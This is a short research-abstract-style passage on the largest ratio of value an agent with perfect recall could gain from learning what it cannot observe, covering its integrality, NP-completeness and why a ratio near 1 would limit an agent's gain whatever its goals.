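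For an agent with perfect recall, the largest possible ratio from learning everything it couldn't observe is always a whole number. Deciding whether this ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, but the calculation is manageable if the agent never confuses more than a few situations at once. A ratio close to 1 would reassure someone worried about what an agent could do with extra information, because it would limit the agent's gain whatever its goals.
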